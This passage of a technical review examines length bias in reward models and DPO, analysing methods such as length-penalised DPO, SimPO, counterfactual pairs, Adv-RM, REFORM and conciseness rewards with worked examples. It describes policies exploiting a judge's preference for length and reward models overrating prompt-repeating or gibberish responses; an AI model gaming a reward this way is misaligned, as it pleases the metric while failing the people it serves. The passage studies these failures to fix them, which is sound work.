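FiMi-RM shortened the policy's answers by almost a third, and the ordinary win rate rose from 61.7% to 67.3%. With Gemma2-9B, the length-controlled win rate rose less, from 57.4% to 59.5%, while mean length fell from 267 to 189 tokens.

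The reward model became less accurate on pairs in which people preferred the longer response. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the loss of a shortcut, since a model that always picked the longer response would score 100% on those pairs. But in some of the newly misjudged pairs, the longer response may have contained something the reader needed, and the accuracy figures don't show which pairs those are. The researchers leave open whether human preferences are independent of length, and note that people often favour thorough explanations and sometimes ask for them.

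The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A fixed penalty fits such a curve badly. Both answers in the worked example are longer than 100 tokens, so on a flat curve the extra 300 tokens would have added no bias. Subtracting another 0.6 from the long answer would then be a mistake even if nobody needed the extra text, because its length had not raised its score. The curve comes from short dialogues, so the curves for other reward models may level off at a different length or not at all.

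One curve for all prompts also does not distinguish between an essay and a conversion of miles to kilometres. Among other methods, Zhao and colleagues mention ALBM (2025), which adjusts the reward according to the prompt.

### Removing a length direction from the activations

*One Bias After Another* doesn't use token counts to correct scores. A reward model first turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, its activations, and a final layer converts these into a score. The researchers collected activations for concise and verbose correct answers to the same math questions. They subtracted the average for concise answers from the average for verbose ones and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction p, along which verbose and concise answers differ most clearly on average. They then removed it from the activations h of every response:

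corrected h = h − (p·h)p

Here p·h measures how far the activations extend in the verbose direction. If the final layer is linear with weights w, the correction lowers the score by (p·h)(p·w). The score therefore falls more for responses whose activations more closely resemble those of verbose answers.

Suppose p·w is 0.2, and p·h is 4 for the 500-token answer and 1 for the 200-token answer. The long answer's score falls by 0.8 to 2.4, and the short answer's falls by 0.2 to 2.6, so the short answer now ranks higher. If p·h for the long answer were only 2, its score would fall by 0.4 to 2.8, and it would still rank first. In principle, this method could treat a long answer with a necessary warning differently from a padded answer of the same length.

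That depends on the examples that define p. To produce the verbose answers, the researchers asked a model to "add more explanation, detail each step thoroughly, and include additional context". Some of that would help a student, so the direction separates long explanations from short ones and does not isolate padding. To isolate padding, a trainer needs different examples, such as pairs that differ only in padding.

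### Whether recent reward models penalise length

The researchers tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept one correct and one incorrect solution. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two to three times as long. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after removing the length direction.

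| Reward model | Concise correct, before | Verbose correct, before | Concise correct, after | Verbose correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa strongly favored wordy answers but barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. The four recent models scored wordy answers lower, and AllenAI-Llama-8B had the largest drop, at 25 points. That model scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one in 44% of cases.

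*One Bias After Another* attributes these drops to a bias against length that developers introduced when they curated data to remove the opposite bias. The experiment alone can't establish this, because the incorrect answers were always short. They averaged 184 words, compared with 171 for the concise correct answers and 477 for the verbose correct ones. Including verbose incorrect answers would have helped to test the interpretation. They should lose to concise correct answers more often than short incorrect ones do if the reward models penalise length, but less often if the models are just less reliable on long text.

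The rewriting may also have introduced mistakes. The researchers verified the original solutions but don't report checking the verbose versions, and a reward model should give a lower score to a solution with a new error. This probably isn't the main cause, because removing one direction raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on verbose answers from 56.2% to 75.5%, which would be surprising if most of the rewrites were wrong.

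Other measurements in the same paper suggest that the four recent reward models don't penalize length in general. When a small model wrote 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem without any instruction about length, the within-problem correlation between score and length was between −0.02 and +0.03 for these reward models. On RewardBench2, which covers many kinds of request, their scores rose with length, with rank correlations from 0.27 to 0.47. Some of that increase may reflect quality, because better answers can be longer.

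The recent models therefore seem to penalize this particular style of rewriting rather than length itself. Such a penalty is reasonable when two answers are equally correct, but here it was often larger than the difference in score between a right answer and a wrong one.

Removing the length direction largely fixed this for three of the four recent models. The improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's fell from 79.8% to 77.9%. The researchers describe the loss as insignificant, but their test allowed a drop of up to five points, about the spread among the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard. The correction also raised the correlation between AllenAI-Llama-8B's scores and length on RewardBench2 from 0.37 to 0.44, so offsetting a penalty on padded math solutions can strengthen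 a preference for length elsewhere.

For chat prompts from AlpacaEval, the researchers built a new direction from the longest and shortest of many sampled answers. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers to each prompt, and compared their method with the calibration of Huang and colleagues. Calibration cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts pooled together. Within a single prompt, however, the correlation was 0.10 before any correction, 0.12 after calibration and 0.04 after removing the direction. Calibration fits one curve to all prompts, so it can miss how score varies with length within a prompt. The within-prompt relation matters more for training because RLHF and DPO compare answers to the same prompt.

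Removing the length bias did little to improve the selection of math solutions. Average accuracy in the best-of-64 test on GSM8K rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa. None of the recent models changed by more than 0.2 points.

### Adding a length term to DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to correct. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, instead put the length penalty into the objective from which DPO is derived. Let r(y) be the reward that explains the raters' choices, |y| the number of tokens in response y, and π_ref the starting model. The policy π should maximise:

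average of [r(y) − α|y|] − β × KL divergence from π_ref

The derivation then takes four steps.

1. The best policy has the same form as in RLHF, with the penalised reward as the score and Z as the rescaling constant for each prompt:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp((r(y) − α|y|)/β) / Z

2. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + α|y| + β log Z

3. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the preferred response y_w beats the rejected response y_l is σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z cancels.

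4. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) + α|y_w| − α|y_l|)

Ordinary DPO is the case α = 0. The extra term attributes part of the raters' choice to length, which leaves less for the policy to learn. The plus sign before α|y_w| means that a longer preferred response lowers the loss, but the policy can't exploit this because the lengths in the data are fixed.

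Suppose that in 60% of comparisons, raters prefer a version that is 40 tokens longer. As in the Git example, this requires a gap of about 0.41. Ordinary DPO creates the whole gap by shifting probability towards the longer version. With α = 0.01, the length term supplies 0.40 of the 0.41, so the policy barely shifts.

The term also changes how strongly each pair affects training. At the start, when the policy equals π_ref, every pair in ordinary DPO has weight σ(0) = 0.5. With α = 0.01, a pair whose preferred response is 40 tokens longer has weight σ(−0.4) ≈ 0.40, and one whose preferred response is 40 tokens shorter has weight σ(0.4) ≈ 0.60.

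Park and colleagues tested the loss on Pythia 2.8B, a small model for 2024, with preference pairs from HH and from TL;DR, a set of Reddit post summaries. Preferred responses in HH averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, and the difference in TL;DR was even smaller. Ordinary DPO still produced answers about twice as long on average as those in the data.

The length term kept answers much closer in length to the starting model's. GPT-4 compared them with the preferred responses in the data, on 256 prompts per dataset. At the same β, the win rate rose slightly on HH and fell slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. Raising β also shortens the answers from ordinary DPO. At equal length, a low β with the length term gave win rates almost 20% higher on HH and 15% higher on TL;DR than ordinary DPO with a higher β.

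During an HH run with ordinary DPO, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data), and the win rate peaked at the same time. With the length term, the win rate rose steadily for two epochs and ended higher, though answers were almost half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly exploits the judge's bias towards length and then fails to learn subtler qualities. Since GPT-4, the judge, tends to favour long answers, the shorter ones probably didn't win because of their length.

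A developer who checks only the original training pairs could miss the length bias. The researchers compared response length with the reward that DPO implies for each response, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The correlation was weak or absent on responses in the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in this reward on answers that the trained policies wrote themselves. The bias appeared even in models trained with the length term.

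### Dividing by length instead

Another group of losses divides by length. Zhao and colleagues describe SimPO (2024) as a version of DPO that removes the reference model π_ref, normalises by length and requires a minimum margin between the two responses. Its implied reward is the average log-probability per token, multiplied by β:

implied reward = (β/|y|) × log π(y)

The loss is −log σ(reward of y_w − reward of y_l − γ), where γ is the required margin.

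Dividing by length addresses a different source of length bias. The implied reward in DPO is a sum over tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a 500-token response gains 5 and a 200-token response gains 2, before multiplication by β. The longer response gains more only because it has more tokens. If the log-probabilities are averaged over tokens instead, both responses gain 0.01.

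However, averaging doesn't penalize extra tokens. If raters preferred the longer response in most pairs, SimPO still trains the policy to make those responses more probable. Park and colleagues' length term reduces the influence of such pairs, and a developer can increase α until answers are short enough. SimPO has no comparable setting, since β and γ apply to every pair regardless of length.

Dividing by length also shrinks the gradient on each token of a long response, a flaw that Liu and colleagues found in GRPO. SimPO could therefore discourage long, padded answers too little when raters reject them. The comparison is inexact because SimPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, while GRPO repeatedly samples new responses from the policy.

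## Adversarial and counterfactual training on padding and elaboration

A trainer can also teach a reward model with examples called counterfactual pairs. Each pair contains two versions of a response that differ only in one chosen attribute, such as padding. With suitable pairs, a reward model could learn to score padding lower than useful detail of the same length. All the results below concern visible answers, and most come from reward models built on open models released in 2023 and 2024.

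### Four versions of one answer

The Git answer already has a label for each sentence, so a trainer can make versions of the answer by adding and removing whole sentences. As before, the prompt has to state whether the user is a beginner or an expert.

| Version | Contents | Words | Rank for a beginner | Rank for an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaborated | Definition, command, warning | 27 | 1 | 2 (tie) |
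| Padded | All of that, plus the restated question and the closing offer | 45 | 2 | 4 |
| Warning cut | Definition, command | 14 | 3 | 2 (tie) |
| Bare | Command | 5 | 4 | 1 |

For the beginner, the padded version ranks above the one without the warning because the 18 extra words take a few seconds to read, while a beginner who doesn't see the warning could lose a day's work.

Suppose the trainer uses only pairs in which the padded version loses to the elaborated one. To see what the reward model learns, take a very simple one that counts the points a beginner needs and the words:

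score = u × needed points + w × words

The elaborated and padded versions both contain three needed points, so u cancels and the gap between their scores is 27w − 45w = −18w. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the loss is −log σ(−18w), which falls as w becomes more negative, so training lowers w and leaves u unchanged. At w = −0.1, the elaborated version has an 86% chance of being preferred.

The same reward model then compares the elaborated version with the one that lacks the warning. The warning adds one needed point, worth u, and 13 words, each worth w, so the gap is u + 13w. If u is 1 and w is −0.1, the gap is −0.3 and the answer with the warning scores lower. Every training label was correct, but the reward model has learned to favor shorter answers.

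Adding a pair in which the elaborated version beats the one without the warning corrects this. Its loss, −log σ(u + 13w), falls when u rises. To get both pairs right, w must be negative and u must exceed 13|w|, so a needed point must add more to the score than its words subtract. With w = −0.1 and u = 3, the score gap is 1.8 for the original pair and 1.7 for the added one.

The trainer can also overdo this. The four versions form six pairs, and for the beginner the longer version wins five of them. A reward model trained on all six could learn to favor long answers. Including the expert's pairs helps because the shorter version wins or ties in those. Matching lengths also helps. If the trainer replaces the 13-word warning with "Let me know if you need help with anything else, and happy coding!", which is also 13 words, both versions have 27 words, so length can't explain the label.

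### Training on examples where padding loses

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, trained reward models on one-sided pairs of this kind. They first measured how far reward models and people disagreed about lengthened answers. GPT-4o answered 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. It then rewrote each answer to be longer while changing nothing else, and rewrote the longer version to be shorter under the same restriction. They compared only the two rewrites, so a preference between them can't come from one being a rewrite and the other an original.

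Three paid raters judged each pair, and the majority vote determined which version people preferred. They preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while four reward models scored it higher in 60.1% on average. Hu and colleagues found that people preferred longer answers, but their study had asked GPT-4 to add detail, whereas the longer versions here were supposed to add no content.

The human verdicts are noisy. The agreement rate for length was 71.9%, the lowest of the five features in the study. This rate counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so all three raters agreed on only about one pair in six.

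To retrain the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing preference pairs and had GPT-4o lengthen the rejected response, leaving the chosen response as the preferred one. They made 1,000 such pairs for length, but none in which a response is rejected because someone removed a needed detail. The pairs also don't isolate padding, because the rejected response was already worse before GPT-4o lengthened it. A reward model could therefore often pick the chosen response without learning anything about length.

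They did the same for vagueness, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and structure (using lists). The table shows changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Change in how often reward models prefer the rewritten version | Change in how often they disagree with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
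| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

Miscalibration is the paper's term for the rate at which reward models disagree with the human majority. The 3.4-point fall for length means the reward models sided with the majority on three or four more pairs in every hundred. This fall is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and it does not measure how long a policy's answers would be.

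A reward model could achieve this much just by choosing short answers more often. If the reward models' choices were unrelated to the human ones, preferring the longer version in 60.1% of pairs would produce disagreement on 53% of them (0.601 × 0.663 + 0.399 × 0.337). Preferring it in 44.9%, the rate after training, would produce disagreement on 48%. Disagreement would therefore fall by about 5 points even if the models couldn't tell which longer answers people dislike. The interval is consistent with the models having learned some of this distinction, but the result doesn't demonstrate that they did.

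For sycophancy, the reward models' disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The models already preferred agreeable answers less often than people did, and training on examples in which such answers always lose widened this gap. Structure followed a similar pattern, though neither increase was statistically significant. Training only on examples in which padded answers lose could likewise worsen the bias of a reward model that already scores wordy answers too low, as several recent ones did with the rewritten math solutions in *One Bias After Another*.

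The vagueness result is more encouraging. GPT-4o rewrote answers to touch on many aspects of a topic without detail, then rewrote the vague versions to be concrete at roughly the same length. A reward model therefore couldn't do well on this test by choosing the shorter answer. Disagreement still fell by nearly 23 points, which suggests that counterfactual training can help a reward model prefer concrete answers to vague ones. The researchers served as the human judges because the questions were about language research. They judged which answer was better but didn't test whether a particular reader needed the extra detail.

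Joint training on 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness reduced the preference for longer versions from 60.1% to 45.2% and the preference for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9% on average. Correcting several features at once may reduce the risk of reward bias substitution, in which correcting one flaw shifts training pressure to another.

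### Crome's two kinds of pair

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use pairs in which content can win as well as lose. Their method, Crome, builds them in three steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a question with its chosen and rejected answers and lists five qualities that matter for that question, such as accuracy and completeness.
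2. It rewrites the rejected answer to improve one quality at a time, and each improved version beats the original. It also rewrites the chosen answer to worsen one quality at a time, and each worsened version loses to the original.
3. The trainer takes two answers to the same question, attaches an unrelated question to both and labels them as a tie.

In the Git example, one could reduce completeness by deleting the warning, so that the longer answer is the better one in the pair. Adding the closing offer would instead reduce conciseness and make the shorter answer better. For a tie, one could use the elaborated and padded versions as responses to "What is the capital of Peru?" Neither answers that question, so neither should score higher for its length or formatting.

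The first kind of pair uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. For a tie, where d is the difference between the two scores, the loss is:

tie loss = −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

It has its minimum of 0.69 when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. (The paper's printed formula subtracts this term from the total, which would push the scores apart, so the sign is presumably a misprint.)

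Rewriting an answer to change only its style may also change its content, in which case a tie is the wrong label. Pairing the original answers with an unrelated question avoids this problem because both texts stay the same. But labeling those answers a tie only trains the reward model not to favor length in irrelevant answers. The model could still learn to favor length in relevant answers, which is where padding matters.

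Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs, with and without these additions. They compared Crome with RRM, an earlier method that adds answers taken from other questions. The table shows accuracy for Bradley-Terry reward models built on Gemma-2-9B.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench, difficult chat | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
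| Ordinary | 79.1% | 58.9% | 61.5% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 69.2% | 65.7% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 65.8% | 69.8% |

Most of Crome's gain over RRM on RewardBench came from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 73.1% to 84.1%. It did worse than RRM on difficult chat. The last column shows results on reWordBench, which repeats RewardBench comparisons after changes that shouldn't alter the winner, such as paraphrases, typos or the words "and true is true" repeated at the end.

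Crome without any tie pairs did worse than every version that included them. In another version, a language model created the ties by rewriting the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping the worse answer's style. This version did best on reWordBench. It is also closer to the problem of verbosity, because both answers in a pair are relevant and may differ in length.

Even so, a reward model that gives the padded and elaborated Git answers equal scores won't correct a policy that already pads, although it doesn't encourage padding. To discourage padding, it has to score the padded answer lower.

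These experiments test general robustness. A reward model can do well on reWordBench by ignoring meaningless additions, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the model would give an answer a lower score if a necessary warning were removed.

### Searching for answers the reward model overrates

A trainer who writes counterfactual pairs has to think of each kind of padding in advance. An adversarial search instead trains a generator to find responses that the reward model overrates, and the trainer adds them to the data as rejected examples. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, call their version Adv-RM. It works as a loop:

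1. Train a generator with reinforcement learning to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low.
2. Keep the responses that score above average on the target and on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly.
3. Pair each one with an ordinary response that the target scores above average, and label the ordinary response as the winner.
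4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Attack the new reward model in the same way, and stop when the attacks no longer succeed.

In the first step, the generator's reward for a response is:

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above the threshold T, and R₁ − C otherwise

R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the second reward model's score. T is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt, and C is a constant large enough to make the second case always worse. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10, a response that scores 1.5 on the target and −2 on the second reward model gets 21.5. A response that scores 1.5 on both gets −13.5, because the agreement suggests that it is actually good.

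The attacks stopped succeeding after two rounds, and a third would have brought little benefit. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the trained policy worse, perhaps because the examples resembled one another. With the two rounds, training used about three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF.

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models of the time. Human judges confirmed that the overrated response was worse in 100% of cases for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The first gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, the second to gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third to text without punctuation. The responses that repeated the prompt resemble the restated question in the Git answer, but they didn't contain an answer.

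In training on real preference data, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps with an Adv-RM reward model as with an ordinary one. In a separate experiment that used a large reward model in place of human judgement, the paper reports that exploiting the reward led to little growth in length. The paper doesn't examine whether the text the policy left out was padding or useful detail, so Adv-RM too is a test of general robustness.

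The method may also be poorly suited to finding padding. It depends on the two reward models disagreeing and, as the paper acknowledges, can miss bad responses that both models overrate. Many reward models share a bias towards length. If both score a padded answer at 1.5, the generator receives a reward of −13.5 and learns to avoid such answers. To find padding, a trainer would need a second reward model that already scores it low, perhaps one trained on counterfactual pairs.

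### Guiding the search with the reward model's own scores

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, which steers a policy as it writes to find responses that the reward model misscores, without needing a second reward model. To find good responses with unfairly low scores, it starts from a policy trained to give preferred responses. At each step, it picks one of the five most likely next tokens, favoring those that lead to a low reward but also weighing their likelihood so that the text stays readable. To find bad responses with unfairly high scores, it uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that lead to a high reward.

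The researchers created variants for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model had fitted most closely. They kept a variant only if the reward model ranked it incorrectly against the other response in its pair. They then added the corrected pairs to the training data and retrained the reward model from scratch. The data were safety preferences from HH and a similar dataset, BeaverTails.

One variant was a long, rambling refusal to suggest a prank with someone's shampoo. It scored −3.6, while a reply suggesting dirt or cat litter scored 0.7. In the corrected pair, the refusal is ranked higher. This is like ranking the padded Git answer above the one without the warning, because in both cases the content matters more than the extra words.

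Pathmanathan and Huang tested the retrained reward models on four kinds of altered text, including verbosity. For verbosity, they had Llama-3-70B lengthen the preferred response in each test pair and measured how often it no longer scored higher than the original rejected response. REFORM reduced these losses on average across the four alterations, but did slightly worse on capitalised words. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails.

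This verbosity test measures whether a reward model tolerates padding: the lengthened version of a preferred response should still outscore the rejected response. A reward model that rewards padding could therefore also pass. The paper gives one example with two scores for each response, apparently from the original and the retrained reward model. The original model gave the preferred response 4.6 and its lengthened version −15.4. The retrained model gave them 3.8 and 4.5, so the lengthened version outscored both the rejected response, at 2.4, and the unpadded version.

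The researchers argue that a tolerant reward model won't lead a policy to produce such text, because training keeps the policy close to a starting model that doesn't write that way. This is plausible for oddly capitalised words but much less convincing for padding, because ordinary chat models already pad their answers.

### Which comparisons the studies tested

Ranking the versions correctly for the beginner in the Git example requires getting at least three comparisons right. The elaborated version must rank above the padded one, and both must rank above the version without the warning.

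| Study | Closest comparison in the Git example | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Elaborated beats padded | Agreement with people about lengthened or vague answers |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Elaborated beats warning cut, in some training pairs | General robustness |
| Bukharin and colleagues | None | General robustness |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | Padded beats warning cut | Robustness, including tolerance of padding |

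Of the four studies, only Bharadwaj and colleagues' directly tested how reward models score unnecessary text, and its clearest gain was on vagueness. None tested whether a reward model trained to penalize padding still rewards a necessary warning.

### Label errors when a model writes the variants

In all four studies, language models wrote the variants and the method assigned the labels. If a variant doesn't have the intended difference, its label can be wrong. In a sample pair from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the shorter answer says that exercise helps the heart and muscles and reduces stress. The longer one adds jogging and cycling as examples, a duration of 30 minutes a day, and exercise's effect on the hormone cortisol. The instruction was to change only the length, but someone planning to exercise might want the duration. Labeling the longer answer as worse would then teach the reward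 model to reject useful detail.

Crome's printed example has a different fault. A user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming, and the language model lists features that raise or lower each quality. It lists "Omission of essential details or context" as an improvement under conciseness, but lists similar omissions as faults under accuracy and completeness. For the Git answer, these conflicting criteria could produce one pair in which the version without the warning wins and another in which it loses.

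Random errors of this kind mostly weaken the training signal. With 10% of labels reversed, the score gap that best fits the data is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, which still favours the right answer. Systematic errors are worse. If the language model treats every safety warning as padding, the reward model's training data contains no correct examples of warnings to offset the wrong ones.

Filtering generated preference pairs can raise their error rate. Crome keeps a pair only if an ordinary reward model gives the assigned label a probability below 80%, which focuses training on difficult cases. But a reasonably good reward model will also give wrong labels a low probability, so the filter tends to keep them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 generated pairs have the wrong label, and the filter keeps 20% of the correct pairs and 80% of the wrong ones. It keeps 190 correct pairs and 40 wrong ones, which raises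 the error rate from 5% to 17%. Crome also runs further checks on the generated pairs, which may remove some of these errors. REFORM keeps only variants that contradict the reward model and trains on them without another round of human labeling, although the researchers suggest adding one.

The choice of writer also affects the result. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with the open model Gemma-3-27B, the accuracy of a reward model that compares two answers directly fell from 72.7% to 67.9% on reWordBench, still above RRM's 64.7%. They didn't measure how much of the difference came from wrong labels.

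For verbosity, a trainer can avoid many of these errors by adding and deleting sentences that people have already labelled, as in the four Git versions. The resulting text is less varied than free rewriting would produce, and a reward model might learn to recognise a few stock phrases. If a language model does the rewriting, the trainer can check it by listing the facts, reasons and warnings in each version. Padding should add nothing to the list, and a version with a missing warning should lack only that warning. People would still have to decide whether the intended reader needs each item.

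## Reward models that score conciseness

A reward model trained on preference pairs can learn that people dislike padding only from the labels. A trainer can instead use a model to score conciseness directly and combine that score with the main reward during reinforcement learning. Because the score depends on the text itself, two responses of the same length can get different scores. The experiments below concern reasoning, mostly in mathematics.

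*Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a small judge to score conciseness, while *ConciseRL* (Dumitru, Peteleaza and colleagues, 2025) prompted a commercial model to do it.

| | Conciseness Reward Model | ConciseRL |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned to give scores | GPT-4.1 mini in the main runs |
| Input | The problem and the solution | The reasoning trace alone |
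| Scale | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 10, divided by 10 |
| Effect on the main reward | Adds a bonus to correct responses | Multiplies the reward for correct responses |

Both methods rely on a model to grade conciseness, which models did poorly in Ghafari and colleagues' tests. Those tests used visible answers, so the result may not hold for mathematics, but neither method's paper reports comparing its judge's grades with human grades.

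### The Conciseness Reward Model

Wang and colleagues made the judge's training data in four steps:

1. They took problems from DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult math problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1.
2. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct wrote two new versions of a solution, one more concise and one more redundant.
3. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored each version for repetition, irrelevant steps and token use. Its prompt asked for low scores where a solution verified its answer again, ran code, or used words where symbols would do.
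4. They kept the redundant versions with low scores and the concise versions with high scores.

This left 65,878 examples for training and validating the 3-billion-parameter judge. The last step probably removes many labelling errors, because the writer's instruction and the score have to agree. But it also removes the most useful hard cases, such as a long solution in which every step is necessary. The concise versions are presumably nearly always shorter, so the judge could learn to predict the score largely from length.

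The judge's score c then enters this reward:

reward = correct × [1 + α × c × (s + d)]

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and α sets the weight of conciseness (1 for Qwen2.5-7B). The fading term s is exp(−step / total steps), which falls from 1 to 0.37 over training. The difficulty term d is exp(share of attempts that are correct), so it rises from 1 towards 2.72 as problems get easier. Wang and colleagues included s to stabilise training, and d because harder problems in DeepMath tend to have longer solutions.

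Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem at the start of training. Two are correct, with conciseness scores of 0.9 and 0.3, so d is exp(0.5), or 1.65. The rewards are 3.38, 1.79, 0 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1.48, +0.35, −0.92 and −0.92. With a reward based only on correctness, the advantages would be +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training still favours both correct attempts over the wrong ones, but it encourages the concise one about four times as strongly as the wordy one.

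The score counts only for correct responses because short wrong ones are easy to write. If the trainer added c to the correctness reward for every response, then on a problem where every attempt failed, the most concise attempt would get the highest advantage. The policy could then learn to answer hard problems briefly and wrongly. With this restriction, all four failed attempts earn zero, so the problem has no effect on training.

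In the example, the fading term reduces the conciseness bonus by only about a quarter, as s + d falls from 2.65 to 2.02 by the end of training. When every attempt is correct, s, d and α make no practical difference, because the rewards then differ only through c and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels any common multiplier. If three attempts score 0.9 and one scores 0.8, the last gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had scored 0.3.

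This helps by restoring some pressure on the easy problems where Wan and colleagues saw traces keep growing, but it also turns small errors by the judge into full-sized advantages.

### Two propositions about training

Wang and colleagues also offer two mathematical arguments for the reward. Proposition 1 holds that if concise responses are more often correct, adding the conciseness score reduces the variance of the gradient estimate, so that each training update is less noisy. With a as the weight on conciseness, the proof splits the variance into three parts:

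new variance = old variance + variance of the added term + 2 × covariance

The covariance in the proof is a times a positive quantity. If a is positive, both added terms are positive and the variance increases. The proof reduces the variance by choosing the a that minimises it, but this a is negative, which would penalise conciseness. The actual reward uses a positive weight, so the proof doesn't support that reward.

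According to Proposition 2, the lower variance makes training converge faster, with the average squared gradient shrinking in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. The derivation relies on Proposition 1, drops a factor of ln T, and treats a smaller upper bound for the new reward as proof of slower progress under the old one. The case for the reward therefore depends on the experiments.

### Results and the ablation

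The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. Plain GRPO rewards only correctness. Two of the other runs add a reward based on token count; one uses a cosine function of length, and the other uses the length reward from the reasoning model Kimi 1.5. MATH-500 and AMC-23 contain competition problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The averages also include two harder mathematics benchmarks.

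| Reward | MATH-500 | AMC-23 | GPQA | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 78.2% | 42.5% | 29.8% | 39.3% | 745 |
| Cosine length reward | 63.4% | 37.5% | 33.8% | 33.7% | 463 |
| Kimi length reward | 66.4% | 47.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% | 423 |
| Conciseness reward | 76.0% | 55.0% | 36.9% | 42.5% | 597 |

Compared with plain GRPO, the conciseness reward cut tokens by 19.9% and raised average accuracy by 3.2 points (8.1% in relative terms). Most of the accuracy gain comes from AMC-23, where the difference is only five problems out of 40. Accuracy fell on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench and didn't change on AIME 2025. The evidence that responses got shorter is fairly convincing, but the accuracy gain may be partly due to chance.

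Llama3.1-8B's average accuracy rose from 15.9% to 16.4% while its mean response length fell from 697 to 425 tokens. The cosine reward reduced the same model's responses to nine tokens and its accuracy to 9.5%.

Wang and colleagues call this kind of failure length collapse. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with the cosine reward, responses became much shorter while the total reward kept rising. Asked to solve an inequality, the resulting model wrote only the final answer. The model trained with the conciseness reward gave the same answer with a short reason, but omitted a separate check at x = 0 that the model trained with plain GRPO had included. With ALP, another length reward, length and reward both fell sharply, which they call training collapse.

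They then tested the gate by replacing it with a plain weighted sum of correctness and conciseness, and the correctness reward on validation problems fell by 9.8%. It fell by 3.9% without the fading term, apparently by 4.9% without the difficulty term, and by 8.3% without both. This supports the gate, but the paper reports collapses only for the two rewards that count tokens, not for the weighted sum.

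The gate also doesn't fully prevent very short responses. Llama3.1-8B trained with the conciseness reward, without supervised fine-tuning first, averaged 107 tokens per response and 10.9% accuracy. Plain GRPO was slightly less accurate and averaged 2,763 tokens, while supervised fine-tuning alone reached 14.3% accuracy.

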